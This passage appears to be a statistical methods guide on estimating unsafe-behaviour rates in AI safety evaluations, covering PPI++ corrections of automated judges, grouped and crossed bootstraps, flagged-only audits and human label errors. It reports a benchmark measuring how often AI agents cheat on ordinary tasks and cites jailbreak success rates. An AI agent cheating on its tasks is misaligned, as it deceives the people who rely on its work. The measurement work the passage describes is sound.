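Drawing scenarios separately for the audited and judge-only transcripts can also make the interval too narrow. A scenario with many unsafe transcripts tends to have more flags and more misses, so it raises both the judge-only rate and the rectifier. If the judge's errors depend only on whether a transcript is unsafe, drawing one set of 200 scenarios for the audit and another for the judge-only transcripts gives a PPI++ standard error of 0.69 points instead of 0.78. Resampling whole scenarios therefore works only if each scenario's audited and judge-only transcripts stay together.

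When the evaluator chooses the audit at random, grouping has a simple effect on the variance. With K scenarios and R transcripts from each,

variance for new scenarios = variance for independent transcripts + (variance of the unsafe rate between scenarios) × (1 − 1/R) / K

For PPI++, this variance is 0.326 + 0.285 = 0.611 squared percentage points. The second term does not depend on the weight the evaluator gives the judge. A random audit covers the scenarios in roughly their true proportions, so differences between scenarios cancel on average in the gap between the judge's two rates, and they remain only in the human rate. The best weight therefore stays at 0.56.

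Neither the judge nor more human labels can reduce the second term. Doubling the audit to 1,000 transcripts would still lower the standard error from 0.78 to 0.67 points, but spreading the same 10,000 transcripts over 400 scenarios would lower it almost as much, to 0.68, without more labelling.

### A standard error without resampling

Broska and Howes derived a formula for PPI++ that replaces the group bootstrap and allows for scenarios in which people have labelled only some of the transcripts. For each scenario g, the evaluator calculates two sums:

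E_g = sum over audited transcripts of (human label − θ̂)

Z_g = sum over audited transcripts of (judge label − p̄) − (n/N) × sum over judge-only transcripts of (judge label − p̄)

Here θ̂ is the corrected rate and p̄ is the judge's rate over all 10,000 transcripts. The standard error is

√[sum over scenarios of (E_g − λZ_g)²] / n

and the best weight λ is the sum of E_g·Z_g divided by the sum of Z_g². In words, the evaluator adds up everything that a scenario contributes to the error of the estimate, then squares the total. The ordinary PPI++ formula squares each transcript's contribution first, so it leaves out the products between transcripts of the same scenario.

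Suppose three transcripts from one scenario are in the audit. People find two of them unsafe, and the judge flags one of those two and passes the third transcript. The judge also flags 20 of the scenario's other 47 transcripts. Then

E_g = 2 − 3 × 0.032 = 1.90

Z_g = (1 − 3 × 0.0438) − (500/9,500) × (20 − 47 × 0.0438) = −0.08

With a weight of 0.56, the scenario's total is 1.95, and its square is 3.8. Squaring each contribution separately and then adding the squares would give only 1.2. A standard error of 0.78 points corresponds to squared totals that sum to 15.3 across all scenarios, so this scenario alone would supply about a quarter of the estimated variance.

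Broska and Howes prove that intervals from this formula approach their stated coverage as the number of groups grows, assuming the groups are independent draws from one population. The chance of a human label may differ between groups but must not depend on the data, so the formula does not cover an audit that oversamples flagged transcripts. The formula estimates the unsafe rate with every transcript weighted equally. Weighting every scenario equally gives a different target if a scenario's unsafe rate is related to its number of transcripts. Broska and Howes's general theory covers both weightings.

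Kluger and colleagues' earlier bootstrap for PPI can handle grouped data, but according to Broska and Howes, it then requires people to label either all or none of each group. A random audit of 500 almost never meets this requirement, since it leaves about 185 scenarios partly labelled. The evaluator would have to audit about ten whole scenarios instead. The five-step bootstrap above allows partly labelled scenarios, because it resamples each scenario together with whatever human labels it has.

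### The television test

Broska and Howes tested the formula on excerpts from two Japanese television news programmes. Annotators had marked the politicians on screen in 67,062 frames, sampled at one per second from 2,266 broadcasts, and a face recognition system had labelled the same footage. The frames correspond to transcripts, the broadcasts to scenarios and the face recognition system to the automated judge.

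The goal was to estimate the share of frames showing the sitting prime minister, which was 10.9%. Within a broadcast, the human labels of two frames had a correlation of 0.71, and the system's errors had a correlation of 0.50. The system missed 18% of the prime minister's appearances and underestimated the share by about 1.8 percentage points. Confidence intervals based on its labels alone covered the true share only about 20% of the time, even when the standard errors accounted for the grouping of frames by broadcast.

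Each of 2,500 simulated studies per setting drew 2,266 broadcasts with replacement and revealed the human labels for some of the frames. In one design, annotators labelled whole broadcasts. In the other, they labelled frames chosen individually, which left most broadcasts partly labelled. The expected share of labelled frames ranged from 5% to 95%. Some of the results were:

| Labels | Coverage, ordinary PPI++ | Coverage, grouped formula | Typical error, human labels alone | Typical error, grouped PPI++ |
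|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, whole broadcasts | 27% | 88% | 3.18 points | 1.36 points |
| 5%, individual frames | 54% | 95% | 0.88 points | 0.73 points |
| 25%, whole broadcasts | 26% | 94% | 1.41 points | 0.83 points |
| 25%, individual frames | 33% | 94% | 0.73 points | 0.71 points |
| 45%, whole broadcasts | 28% | 95% | 1.03 points | 0.75 points |
| 45%, individual frames | 29% | 95% | 0.71 points | 0.70 points |

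The typical error is the root mean square error, which combines bias and chance variation. Across all settings, ordinary 95% PPI++ intervals covered the true share in 25% to 54% of studies. They were one-sixth to one-third as wide as the grouped intervals. Coverage fell as annotators labelled more individual frames, because the ordinary formula treated every extra frame as new information while the number of broadcasts stayed the same.

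Intervals from the grouped formula covered the true share in 93% to 95% of studies in every setting except the design with 5% of the broadcasts labelled in full, where coverage was 88%. In that design, intervals from the human labels alone, also with grouped standard errors, reached only 90% coverage.

The simulation drew its broadcasts independently, so the formula's main assumption held by construction. The simulation shows that the formula can work despite very strong dependence within groups, but not whether the scenarios in a safety evaluation are independent of one another.

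### Spreading the human labels

With 5% of the frames labelled, concentrating the labels in whole broadcasts nearly doubled the typical error compared with spreading them over all the broadcasts. Broska and Howes also simulated intermediate designs, 209 in all. Apart from simulation noise, the error for a given number of labels was smallest when annotators spread them over all the broadcasts. The choice mattered less with more labels, and once annotators had labelled at least half of the frames, concentrating the labels raised the error by no more than 7%.

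The judge helped most in the less efficient design, where annotators labelled whole broadcasts. When they labelled up to 15% of the broadcasts, adding the judge's labels cut the error by about half. When they labelled individually chosen frames instead, adding the judge's labels cut the error by at most 17%, and usually by 5% or less. Human labels spread across many broadcasts already capture how the broadcasts differ, so most of the remaining error comes from which broadcasts the study happened to include.

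The same contrast appears in the safety example. If people label ten whole scenarios, the human labels alone give a standard error of 2.5 points for new scenarios. In theory, adding the judge reduces this to 0.94 points if its errors depend only on whether a transcript is unsafe. The best weight would then be about 1.1, because a scenario's flag rate over 50 transcripts is much better evidence than a single flag. But ten scenarios are too few to estimate this weight reliably. A random audit gives a standard error of 0.93 points without the judge and 0.78 with it.

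Broska and Howes give a variance formula for comparing such designs in advance, and its predictions were within 5% of the simulated errors in all 209 designs. But those predictions used variances and correlations calculated from the complete data. An evaluator would have to estimate them from a pilot study with at least two labelled transcripts in some of the scenarios, and Broska and Howes warn that a small pilot can produce a negative variance forecast. The formula also leaves out cost. Labelling whole groups may be cheaper per label, for instance if a labeller has to learn the background of each scenario.

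### When there are few groups

The setting with 88% coverage had about 113 fully labelled broadcasts, but relatively few of them probably determined most of the estimate, because the broadcasts contributed between 3 and 438 frames each and the prime minister's appearances were concentrated in some of them. In a related test, Broska and Howes estimated how much the prime minister's screen time changed after Shinzō Abe left office. Coverage was 81% with only about 15 labelled broadcasts from the later period.

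The group bootstrap gives intervals that are too narrow when there are few groups, even if the groups are equal in size. For an average over G groups, the bootstrap standard error is too small by a factor of √((G − 1)/G), or about 5% for ten groups and 2% for 25. The percentile interval also doesn't account for the error in estimating the variation between groups. If the group averages were normally distributed, a 95% percentile interval would have about 90% coverage with ten groups and 93% with 25. Correcting the standard error and replacing the normal multiplier of 1.96 with the t distribution value (2.26 for ten groups, 2.06 for 25) would restore 95% coverage in this ideal case.

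Resampling whole scenarios works poorly when misbehaviour is rare. If a model misbehaves in only 3% of scenarios, 47% of studies that use 25 scenarios will include none in which it misbehaves. Every resample then gives a rate of zero, as also happens when an audit contains no unsafe transcripts.

An exact binomial bound can help here if people have labelled every run. When none of 25 independent scenarios produces an unsafe transcript, the upper limit for the share of scenarios that would produce one in the same number of runs is

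1 − 0.025^(1/25) = 13.7%

This is also an upper limit on the unsafe rate in new scenarios, because the average rate cannot exceed the share of scenarios with at least one unsafe run. The limit is loose, and more runs of the same 25 scenarios would not lower it.

For linear regression, econometricians have developed small-sample corrections and the wild cluster bootstrap, which multiplies each group's residuals by a random number instead of redrawing the groups. Broska and Howes have not yet adapted either to PPI++.

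The AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which has a benchmark of this size, in December 2026. The benchmark compares 20 models by the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for its Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Claude Opus 5.5's rate was 4.1%, with an interval of 1.2% to 7.8%, and that each variant of a scenario was repeated five times.

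With five runs in each of 25 scenarios, each run counted as cheating would add 0.8 percentage points to the rate. Rates such as 4.1% are not multiples of 0.8, so some scenarios must have more than one variant or a different number of runs. The interval extends further above the estimate than below it. Percentile intervals from resampling scenarios often have this shape, but other methods can produce it too. If an automated judge decides which runs count as cheating, the interval should also include the uncertainty from correcting the judge's errors.

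Faisal says the 25 scenarios belong to 11 environments. If scenarios in the same environment share files, tools or an obvious loophole, a model that cheats in one may well cheat in the others. The evaluator should then draw whole environments, with all their scenarios and runs. With 11 groups, the percentile interval's coverage would be about 91% in the ideal case. Scenarios that come from one template should also be drawn together. As a rule, the bootstrap should draw the largest groups that are independent of one another.

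The difference between two models run on the same scenarios can be estimated more precisely than either model's rate. Each resample should keep both models' runs from every scenario it draws and calculate the difference, so that unusually tempting scenarios affect both rates. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 implies a standard error of about 1.7 points. If two models both had that standard error and their estimated rates had a correlation of 0.7, the standard error of the difference would be 1.3 points. Treating the rates as independent would give 2.4 points. Two models' separate intervals can therefore overlap even when the scenarios provide good evidence of a difference.

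### The same scenarios or new ones

Resampling scenarios makes sense only if the evaluator regards them as a sample, and there is a reasonable case against that view. Researchers usually write or select a benchmark's scenarios rather than drawing them at random from all possible ones, so an interval for "new scenarios" assumes a sampling process that never took place. Also, two laboratories that run the same benchmark may want to know only whether their results differ by more than chance variation between runs.

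Most safety claims extend beyond the benchmark, which is a reason to treat its scenarios as a sample. An interval that treats the original scenarios as fixed leaves out the variation between possible sets of scenarios, even though that variation still adds uncertainty to those claims.

An invented evaluation of 25 scenarios with five runs each shows how much can depend on this choice. People grade all 125 runs and find five in which the model cheated, a rate of 4%. The percentile intervals are:

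| Where the model cheated | Runs resampled within each scenario | Whole scenarios resampled |
|---|---|---|
| In all five runs of one scenario | 4.0% to 4.0% | 0% to 12% |
| In one run of each of five scenarios | 0.8% to 7.2% | 0.8% to 7.2% |

When all the cheating occurs in one scenario, the zero-width interval would be right for the fixed benchmark if the model really always cheats there and never elsewhere. As evidence about other tasks, however, the evaluation has found one problematic scenario out of 25. The intervals agree in the second row because the five cheating runs tell the evaluator little about which scenarios are worse. (With only five runs per scenario, resampling within them also makes the standard error about 11% too small.)

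In the example with 10,000 transcripts, each target again requires its own resampling scheme. The standard errors for PPI++ are:

| Target | What to resample | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| The 10,000 transcripts themselves | Audited pairs only, allowing for the 5% already read | 0.54 points |
| New transcripts from the same 200 scenarios | Audited pairs and judge-only transcripts, separately | 0.57 points |
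| Transcripts from new scenarios | Whole scenarios, with all their transcripts | 0.78 points |

When the target is the safety rate on new transcripts from the same scenarios, the evaluator can't resample within each scenario because most have too few audited transcripts. The two-part bootstrap is nearly right for this target because the evaluator chose the audited transcripts at random from the whole file. The correct standard error is 0.56 points.

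The disagreement is mainly about which claim the evaluator is making, so reporting both intervals would avoid most of it. If there is room for only one, the interval for new scenarios seems better for a claim about how safe a model is. It still assumes that new scenarios would resemble the old ones, so the uncertainty about behaviour elsewhere should be considered at least as large.

### Scenarios crossed with attacks

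Groupings can overlap, as when every attack appears in every scenario. Suppose the 50 transcripts from each scenario come from the same five attacks, with ten runs of each. Every resample of whole scenarios then includes all five attacks, so the interval applies to new scenarios under those same attacks.

A claim about attacks in general needs another source of variation. If human labels covered every transcript, the variance of the unsafe rate would be

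(variance between scenarios)/200 + (variance between attacks)/5 + remainder

Suppose the intraclass correlation is 0.2 for transcripts that share a scenario and 0.02 for those that share an attack. A correlation of 0.02 corresponds to a standard deviation of 2.4 percentage points between the unsafe rates of different attacks. Scenarios then contribute 0.29 squared percentage points to the variance, attacks 1.16 and everything else 0.02. Attacks contribute four times as much as scenarios, despite the weaker correlation, because there are only five of them. Including the attack contribution raises the standard error of PPI++ with the random audit from 0.78 points to 1.33.

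Art Owen's pigeonhole bootstrap, published in 2007, draws the scenarios and the attacks separately, both with replacement. If a resample draws a scenario twice and an attack three times, each transcript from that combination enters six times. With many scenarios and many attacks, the average bootstrap variance is approximately

(variance between scenarios)/(number of scenarios) + (variance between attacks)/(number of attacks) + 3 × remainder

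The remainder is counted three times because noise in the individual combinations also makes the scenario averages and the attack averages vary. This makes the interval somewhat too wide, mainly when the remainder is large. Peter McCullagh showed in 2000 that no bootstrap is exact for crossed data.

In *Bootstrap Inference under General Two-way Clustering*, Hounyo and Lin (2026) study linear regression, of which an average is the simplest case. They divide crossed data into five regimes according to how strongly each grouping affects the estimate. In three of these regimes, the estimate approaches a normal distribution as the number of groups of each kind grows, including when at least one grouping has a strong effect.

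The other two regimes involve interactions between scenarios and attacks. If each attack works unusually well in some scenarios and unusually badly in others, these differences can nearly cancel in the average for each scenario and each attack. The error in the overall rate can then behave like the product of two averages, one over scenarios and one over attacks. A product of two normal variables has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal curve, so 1.96 standard errors is the wrong margin for a 95% interval.

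Hounyo and Lin can handle this if the interactions dominate, but not if the groupings also have an intermediate effect of their own. They prove four negative results about uniform accuracy, meaning accuracy that holds across all the data-generating processes considered, once the samples are large enough:

- No method is uniformly consistent when the components that determine the regression estimates are heterogeneous.
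- No method is uniformly consistent in the regime that combines interactions with an intermediate grouping effect.
- No test can uniformly distinguish that regime from one of the four manageable ones.
- A method that is uniformly valid in the four manageable regimes cannot also be uniformly conservative in the fifth, so making the intervals wider as a precaution is not a general solution.

These results do not rule out accurate intervals for a particular evaluation. In the example, the average differences between scenarios and between attacks account for about 98% of the variance of a fully labelled rate. This suggests that grouping is strong enough for the normal approximation to work, provided there are enough scenarios and attacks. The more immediate problem is that there are only five attacks. A variance estimated from five normally distributed values has a relative standard error of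 about 70%, so no resampling scheme could reliably estimate how much new attacks would differ. It would be more informative to report the rate for each attack and to limit the overall interval to those five.

For larger crossed designs, Hounyo and Lin propose identifying the regime from the data and then applying a matching wild bootstrap. Their procedure is uniformly valid in the four manageable regimes and allows neighbouring groups to depend on one another, as successive days might. It does not correct for a judge's errors, and Broska and Howes leave crossed groupings to future work. An evaluator with a judge and many attacks could run the pigeonhole bootstrap and recompute all three rates in each resample, which would probably err towards an interval that is too wide.

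## Errors that resampling transcripts cannot show

Resampling whole scenarios widens the interval because the set of scenarios changes from one resample to the next. An error that is the same in every resample does not widen it. If people never read the transcripts that the judge passed, no resample can show which of those were unsafe. Error rates borrowed from another model, the choice of judge and mistakes in the human labels also stay the same across resamples. Any of these can move the estimate by more than the reported margin, and detecting them takes extra data or an explicit assumption.

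### Audits that cover only flagged transcripts

If people read only the transcripts the judge flags, they miss any unsafe ones it passes, and resampling does not reveal the error. When unsafe behaviour is rare, this approach can take fewer labels than a random audit; here the judge flagged 438 of the 10,000 transcripts, and the random audit used 500. Suppose people read all 438 and find 263 unsafe, or 60%. Counting every passed transcript as safe gives a rate of 2.6%, and resampling the 10,000 transcripts gives an interval of 2.3% to 2.9%. But if 0.6% of the passed transcripts are unsafe, as in the random audit, the true rate is 3.2%, which is above the interval.

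Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, faced the same problem early in the pandemic, when health services mostly tested people with symptoms. They wrote the infection rate as a sum over tested and untested people. For the flagged-only audit, the sum is

θ = share flagged × unsafe share among flagged + share passed × unsafe share among passed

The evaluator knows everything here except the unsafe share in the last term, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The number of unsafe transcripts is therefore between 263 and 263 + 9,562, so the unsafe rate is between 2.6% and 98%. The gap between these bounds equals the share of transcripts that nobody read, and labelling the flagged ones more carefully cannot reduce it. Bounds on an infection rate can be wide for the same reason. Illinois had tested about 0.5% of its population for COVID-19 by 6 April 2020, so without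 further assumptions the bounds on its infection rate were at least 99.5 percentage points apart.

Manski and Molinari narrowed their bounds by assuming that untested people were infected no more often than tested ones. The equivalent assumption about a judge is that passed transcripts are unsafe no more often than flagged ones. Few people would dispute this, but it only lowers the upper limit to 60%. With this kind of assumption and stated limits on the test's accuracy, the bounds on the infection rate in Illinois were 0.1% to 51.7%. Such wide bounds can still be useful. In Italy, 12.5% of confirmed cases had died, but the bounds showed that at most 8.6% of all infected people had died.

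A stronger assumption limits how selective the testing was. Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, measured selectivity with an odds ratio, κ (kappa, unrelated to Cohen's kappa). For a judge, κ is the odds that it flags an unsafe transcript divided by the odds that it flags a safe one. This equals the odds that a flagged transcript is unsafe divided by the odds that a passed one is. The odds that a flagged transcript is unsafe are 263 to 175, or 1.5. If κ is at least 10, the odds for a passed transcript are at most 0.15. At most 13% of the passed transcripts are then unsafe, and the upper limit for the whole batch is 15%. In the random audit, κ was about 240, but there were only three misses, so the data are compatible with any value above about 56.

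| What the evaluator adds to the 438 labels | Bounds on the unsafe rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.6% to 98% |
| Assumption: passed transcripts are unsafe no more often than flagged ones | 2.6% to 60% |
| Assumption: κ is at least 10 | 2.6% to 15% |
| Assumption: κ is at least 50 | 2.6% to 5.4% |
| Assumption: the judge's sensitivity is between 70% and 95% | 2.8% to 3.8% |
| Labels on 100 random passed transcripts, all safe | 2.6% to 6.1% |

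Unsafe flagged transcripts make up a share θ·q1 of the batch, so the sensitivity row calculates θ as 2.63% divided by the sensitivity, q1. This row gives the narrowest bounds, but an audit of only flagged transcripts provides no evidence for the assumed range of sensitivity. The last row needs no assumption about the judge. If people find no unsafe transcripts among 100 randomly chosen passed transcripts, the exact binomial upper limit on the unsafe share of passed transcripts is 3.6%, which adds 3.5 points to the 2.6%.

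The human audit has to be large enough and random. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, a 2026 study of how people mistreat chatbots, set aside 300 conversation turns that its detector had not flagged, but an author labelled only the first 29. Even if the detector had been right about all 29, it could have missed mistreatment in up to 12% of unflagged turns. If all 300 had been labelled and the detector had been right about every one, that limit would have been 1.2%. Another part of the audit covered a slice of a file sorted by category, so all of its labels came from one category, which was not among those that mattered most in the results.

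An evaluator can also limit misses by choosing which transcripts people read. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) describes a method that uses the judge's confidence to allocate human review and aims to let at most a chosen share of unsafe responses escape that review. The paper tests it on 7,040 responses from SORRY-Bench, of which people had judged 30% unsafe, and 1,361 from StrongREJECT, of which people had judged 21% unsafe. If such a method kept the share of unsafe transcripts that escape review below 10% and reviewers found 263, the batch would contain at most 292, or 2.9%. The benchmarks gave the method a far higher proportion of unsafe responses to learn from than a batch with a rate of 3% would.

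### Error rates borrowed from another model

Human labels are expensive, so an evaluator may want to reuse an old audit for a new model, a new attack or a later month. Suppose the audit of 500 came from an earlier model and the new model is unsafe 10% of the time. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity have not changed, it will flag about 9.5% of the new model's 10,000 transcripts. With the old audit, the estimators from earlier sections would give:

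| Estimator | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Old audit alone | 3.0% | 1.5% to 4.5% |
| PPI++, with the old weight of 0.56 | 6.1% | 5.0% to 7.2% |
| PPI | 8.5% | 7.1% to 9.9% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 10.0% | 7.0% to 13.0% |

Only the Rogan-Gladen interval contains the true rate. Lee and colleagues explain this by treating the probability that the judge flags a safe or an unsafe transcript as a property of the judge, while the share of unsafe transcripts depends on the data set. Rogan-Gladen reuses only the judge's two error rates from the old audit, but PPI reuses the rectifier, which also depends on how many transcripts are unsafe. The old rectifier is −1.0 points, but the correct one for the new model is +0.5 because there are now more misses than false alarms. PPI++ has a similar problem because its weight reflects the old audit, in which 60% of flagged transcripts were unsafe, compared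 with 84% for the new model.

Lee and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation. They fixed the true rate in the evaluated data at 50% and varied the rate in the labelled data from 25% to 75%. Of the estimators they compared, only Rogan-Gladen remained unbiased when the two rates differed.

The argument depends on the judge treating both models alike. Fiedler derived the bias when it does not:

bias = [θ × (change in sensitivity) − (1 − θ) × (change in specificity)] / J

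Here θ is the new model's unsafe rate, each change is the new model's value minus the old one's, and J is Youden's J from the borrowed audit. In the earlier example of a model that writes longer answers, the unsafe rate is 3% and the judge flags 3% of the safe transcripts, compared with about 1.65% for the old model. The bias is 0.97 × 1.35/0.78, or 1.7 points, so the corrected rate would be 4.7% on average. A fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70% would lower the estimate by only 0.4 points. If J were 0.3 instead of 0.78, the same rise in flagged safe transcripts would cause a bias of 4.4 points.

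The division by J remains even with another estimator. Fiedler shows that PPI++ can transfer a human rate from one model to another without bias only if its weight is 1/J, the same as Rogan-Gladen's.

As a partial remedy, Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the judge's error rates separately for groups such as short and long responses, correcting each group's rate, and averaging the results. Suppose the judge flags 1% of safe short responses and 4% of safe long ones. Its false-alarm rate would be 1.6% for the old model if a fifth of that model's safe responses were long, and 3% for the new model if two thirds were. Correcting by length would then remove the bias. This works only if length explains the whole change in the false-alarm rate, and it splits the audit's 15 unsafe transcripts into even smaller groups.

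### A comparison with the wrong sign

Borrowed error rates are especially risky when the evaluator compares two models, because the bias usually affects only one of them. Fiedler simulated two models whose true accuracies differed by five points, setting the judge's sensitivity equal to its specificity on each model. In one series, J (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) was fixed at 0.3 for the first model and rose for the second. By the time the gap in J reached 0.3, Rogan-Gladen with shared error rates had a larger bias and lower coverage than the uncorrected judge. In another series, the gap was only 0.05, but intervals based on shared error rates undercovered even at moderate values of J. PPI++ with separate labels for each model stayed close to its stated coverage.

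Fiedler then tested the methods on real data. Two small language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered 717 biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The judge, Mistral Large, saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether it led to the correct one. Fiedler used a third of the questions to estimate the judge's error rates and the rest as the test set, where Gemma was right 76.6% of the time and Qwen 71.8%. The estimates of Gemma's lead were:

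| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected judge | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The true lead was +4.8 points. Correcting the judge with Qwen's labels made an already wrong estimate worse, and the interval was far from zero. The bootstrap resampled both the labelled and the test questions, but every resample applied Qwen's error rates to Gemma. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, produced the same reversal, with an estimate of −21.8 points. PPI++ got the direction right, but its interval also excluded the true lead. This result comes from one split of one set of questions, so it shows that such a reversal can happen but not how often.

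To check whether two models can share error rates, Fiedler proposes estimating J for each model and the difference between the two values, ΔJ, with confidence intervals for all three. For biology, the judge's J was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, and the interval for ΔJ, −0.46 to −0.13, excluded zero, a clear warning against sharing. For mathematics, the interval for ΔJ, −0.25 to 0.02, included zero, so the check gave no warning. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind Qwen, with an interval of −15.6 to −3.0, although the two models were almost equally accurate. Fiedler therefore treats an interval that includes zero as necessary but not sufficient for sharing error rates.

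Two errors can also cancel by luck. On law questions, Mistral Large rated about 70% of each model's answers correct, when the true figures were 33% and 31%. Its uncorrected estimate of the difference between the models was still almost exactly right.

ΔJ is a weak check when unsafe behaviour is rare. An audit with 15 unsafe transcripts estimates J with a standard error of about 0.10, so ΔJ between two such audits has a margin of error of about ±0.29. The change in the false-alarm rate from 1.65% to 3% alters J by only 0.01, but it biases the corrected rate by 1.7 points. Comparing the two false-alarm rates directly is more useful, but measuring their difference to within 0.4 points would take labels on about 8,000 safe transcripts from each model. A fresh random audit of 500 transcripts needs far fewer labels and makes the comparison unnecessary.

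### One judge among many

An evaluator who had picked a different judge would have got different labels. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured how much this matters with some 350,000 judgments of chat responses. The main design had nine judges score 42 systems, each a language model with a particular prompt configuration, on a scale from 0 to 5. Anand divides a score into effects of the system, the item (the question asked) and the judge, plus interactions between them. When two systems answer the same items and face the same judges, the error variance of each system's average score is

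(system × item)/I + (system × judge)/K + (system × item × judge)/(I·K) + (run-to-run noise)/(I·K·R)

where each bracket stands for a variance, and I, K and R are the numbers of items, judges and repeated runs. The system-by-judge variance reflects how far a judge favours some systems more than other judges do. Its term does not contain I. With one judge, adding items shrinks every other term towards zero and leaves this one unchanged.

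The size of the term depends on which judges count as alternatives. Anand measures reliability as the share of variance in average scores due to real differences between systems. On MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, one judge with unlimited items could reach a reliability of at most 0.60 if all nine judges counted as alternatives, and 0.80 if only the six current ones did. Bootstrapping only the items gave margins that were too small by a factor of 1.3 to 2.8. When judges chose the better of two responses, the limit rose to 0.99, but a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first. The same algebra applies to safety labels, but the figures may not, because these judges rated quality.

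Whether the interval should include this variance depends on how the evaluator uses the judge. Suppose five equally suitable judges would flag 3.1%, 3.6%, 4.4%, 5.2% and 5.9% of the same 10,000 transcripts. The standard deviation between them is 1.1 points, over five times the 0.2-point standard error from resampling one judge's labels. An interval for the rate that judges of this kind would report has to include this variation. The variation includes differences in the judges' general strictness, which cancel when the evaluator compares two models using the same judge but not when estimating one model's rate.

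If the evaluator corrects a judge with a random audit of the same model's transcripts, the variance between judges does not belong in the interval, because the estimates from all five judges would be centred on the human rate. The variance between judges does matter when the judge's error rates come from another model's transcripts, because reusing them assumes that the judge treats both models alike. The system-by-judge variance measures departures from that assumption.

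Labels from one judge cannot reveal this variance. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 grade short answers against ten-point checklists with known correct verdicts. A standard reliability coefficient was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones, although 4.7% of the judge's verdicts were wrong. In simulations at the same error rate, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on the mix of answers. Zhu concludes that a claim about the judge needs either correct labels or a design that varies the judge or its prompt.

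The practical check is to regrade a sample with other judges. These should be different models, since Anand found that switching providers for the same model produced at most 5% as much disagreement as switching models. Anand also found that the software initially returned stored answers to 99.8% of repeated requests, which made the judges look perfectly consistent. Judges can also agree with each other and still be inaccurate. On a summarisation data set, moving from one judge and ten items to nine judges and 50 items raised reliability from 0.71 to 0.96, but the correlation with the experts' ranking rose only from 0.60 to 0.71.

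### Mistakes in the human labels

Every corrected estimate treats the human label as the truth. Suppose labellers call 1% of safe transcripts unsafe and miss 10% of the unsafe ones. An audit rate of 3.0% would then correspond to a true rate of

(0.030 − 0.010) / (0.90 − 0.010) = 2.2%

PPI and PPI++ estimates would also be too high by the same 0.8 points on average, because the rectifier moves the judge's rate to the human rate. A larger audit would narrow the interval without removing this error.

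*AI Security Leaderboard* reports a check of some of its own labels. Its judge and its human labellers disagreed on 84 of 600 jailbreak attempts. Reviewers relabelled those 84 without seeing either verdict and reversed the human label in 18 cases. Of the judge's 74 apparent misses, 16 were not jailbreaks, and two of its ten apparent false alarms were real jailbreaks. These corrections lowered the judge's measured miss rate from 28.5% to 23.6% and its false-alarm rate from 2.9% to 2.3%.

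The effect was largest where jailbreaks were rarest. In a random sample of 100 attempts on GPT-5.5, the labellers first counted five successful jailbreaks, which gives an exact interval of 1.6% to 11.3%. The review reversed all five labels. A bootstrap of the original labels would not have pointed to a rate of zero, because almost every resample would have contained at least one of the five.

A review limited to disputed labels can only bring the human labels closer to the judge's, because each reversal turns a disagreement into an agreement. The team did not review the 516 cases in which the judge and labeller agreed, and both may have been wrong in some of them. Two people had independently labelled a fifth of the sample, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.80, which implies that they disagreed on about 10% of those cases. If they made mistakes independently and at the same rate, the 600 labels would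 have contained about 30 errors, a dozen more than the review found. This estimate is rough because some disagreements concern borderline cases with no clear answer.

The example audit has eight false alarms and three misses. If the same kind of review reclassified two of the false alarms as unsafe and one of the misses as safe, the PPI estimate would rise from 3.4% to 3.6% and its standard error would fall from 0.69 to 0.60 percentage points. Part of that fall is a real improvement, because the review removes noise. But the review also misses any unsafe transcripts among the 477 that both the judge and the labeller called safe. If reviewers reread 100 of those and changed none, up to 3.6% of the 477, or 17 transcripts, could still be unsafe, which is more than the 15 already found. For rare behaviour, a second independent label on the whole audit seems worthwhile.

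Some transcripts have no clear label. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two raters labelled 240 responses and settled their disagreements, but 108 were still labelled ambiguous or partial compliance. That sample deliberately included many responses on which automatic judges disagreed, so the share is far higher than in an ordinary batch. An evaluator can report two rates, one counting ambiguous transcripts as safe and the other counting them as unsafe. If five of the 15 unsafe transcripts in the audit and five of the safe ones were ambiguous, these rates would be 2.0% and 4.0%.

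Labelling a transcript twice cannot reveal a mistake that all labellers make, such as one caused by a misleading instruction. Under the leaderboard's instructions, a response that gives working directions for a different harmful task than the one requested does not count as a jailbreak. Another laboratory might reasonably count it as one, and the labellers on each team could still agree perfectly with each other.

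### Stated limits on the judge's errors

When labels are scarce, an evaluator can add outside knowledge about the judge. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) does this with constrained maximum likelihood. The method finds the unsafe rate, sensitivity and false-alarm rate that together make the observed labels most probable, considering only error rates within stated limits.

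Accurate limits can greatly reduce the standard error, which would fall from 0.57 to 0.24 points if the evaluator in the example knew both of the judge's error rates exactly. But wrong limits cause a bias that more data will not remove. Shen and colleagues' formula for small errors shows that fixing the false-alarm rate half a point too low would raise the estimate by about 0.6 points, more than twice the 0.24-point standard error. At an unsafe rate of 3%, an error in the false-alarm rate biases the estimate 32 times as much as an equal error in the sensitivity.

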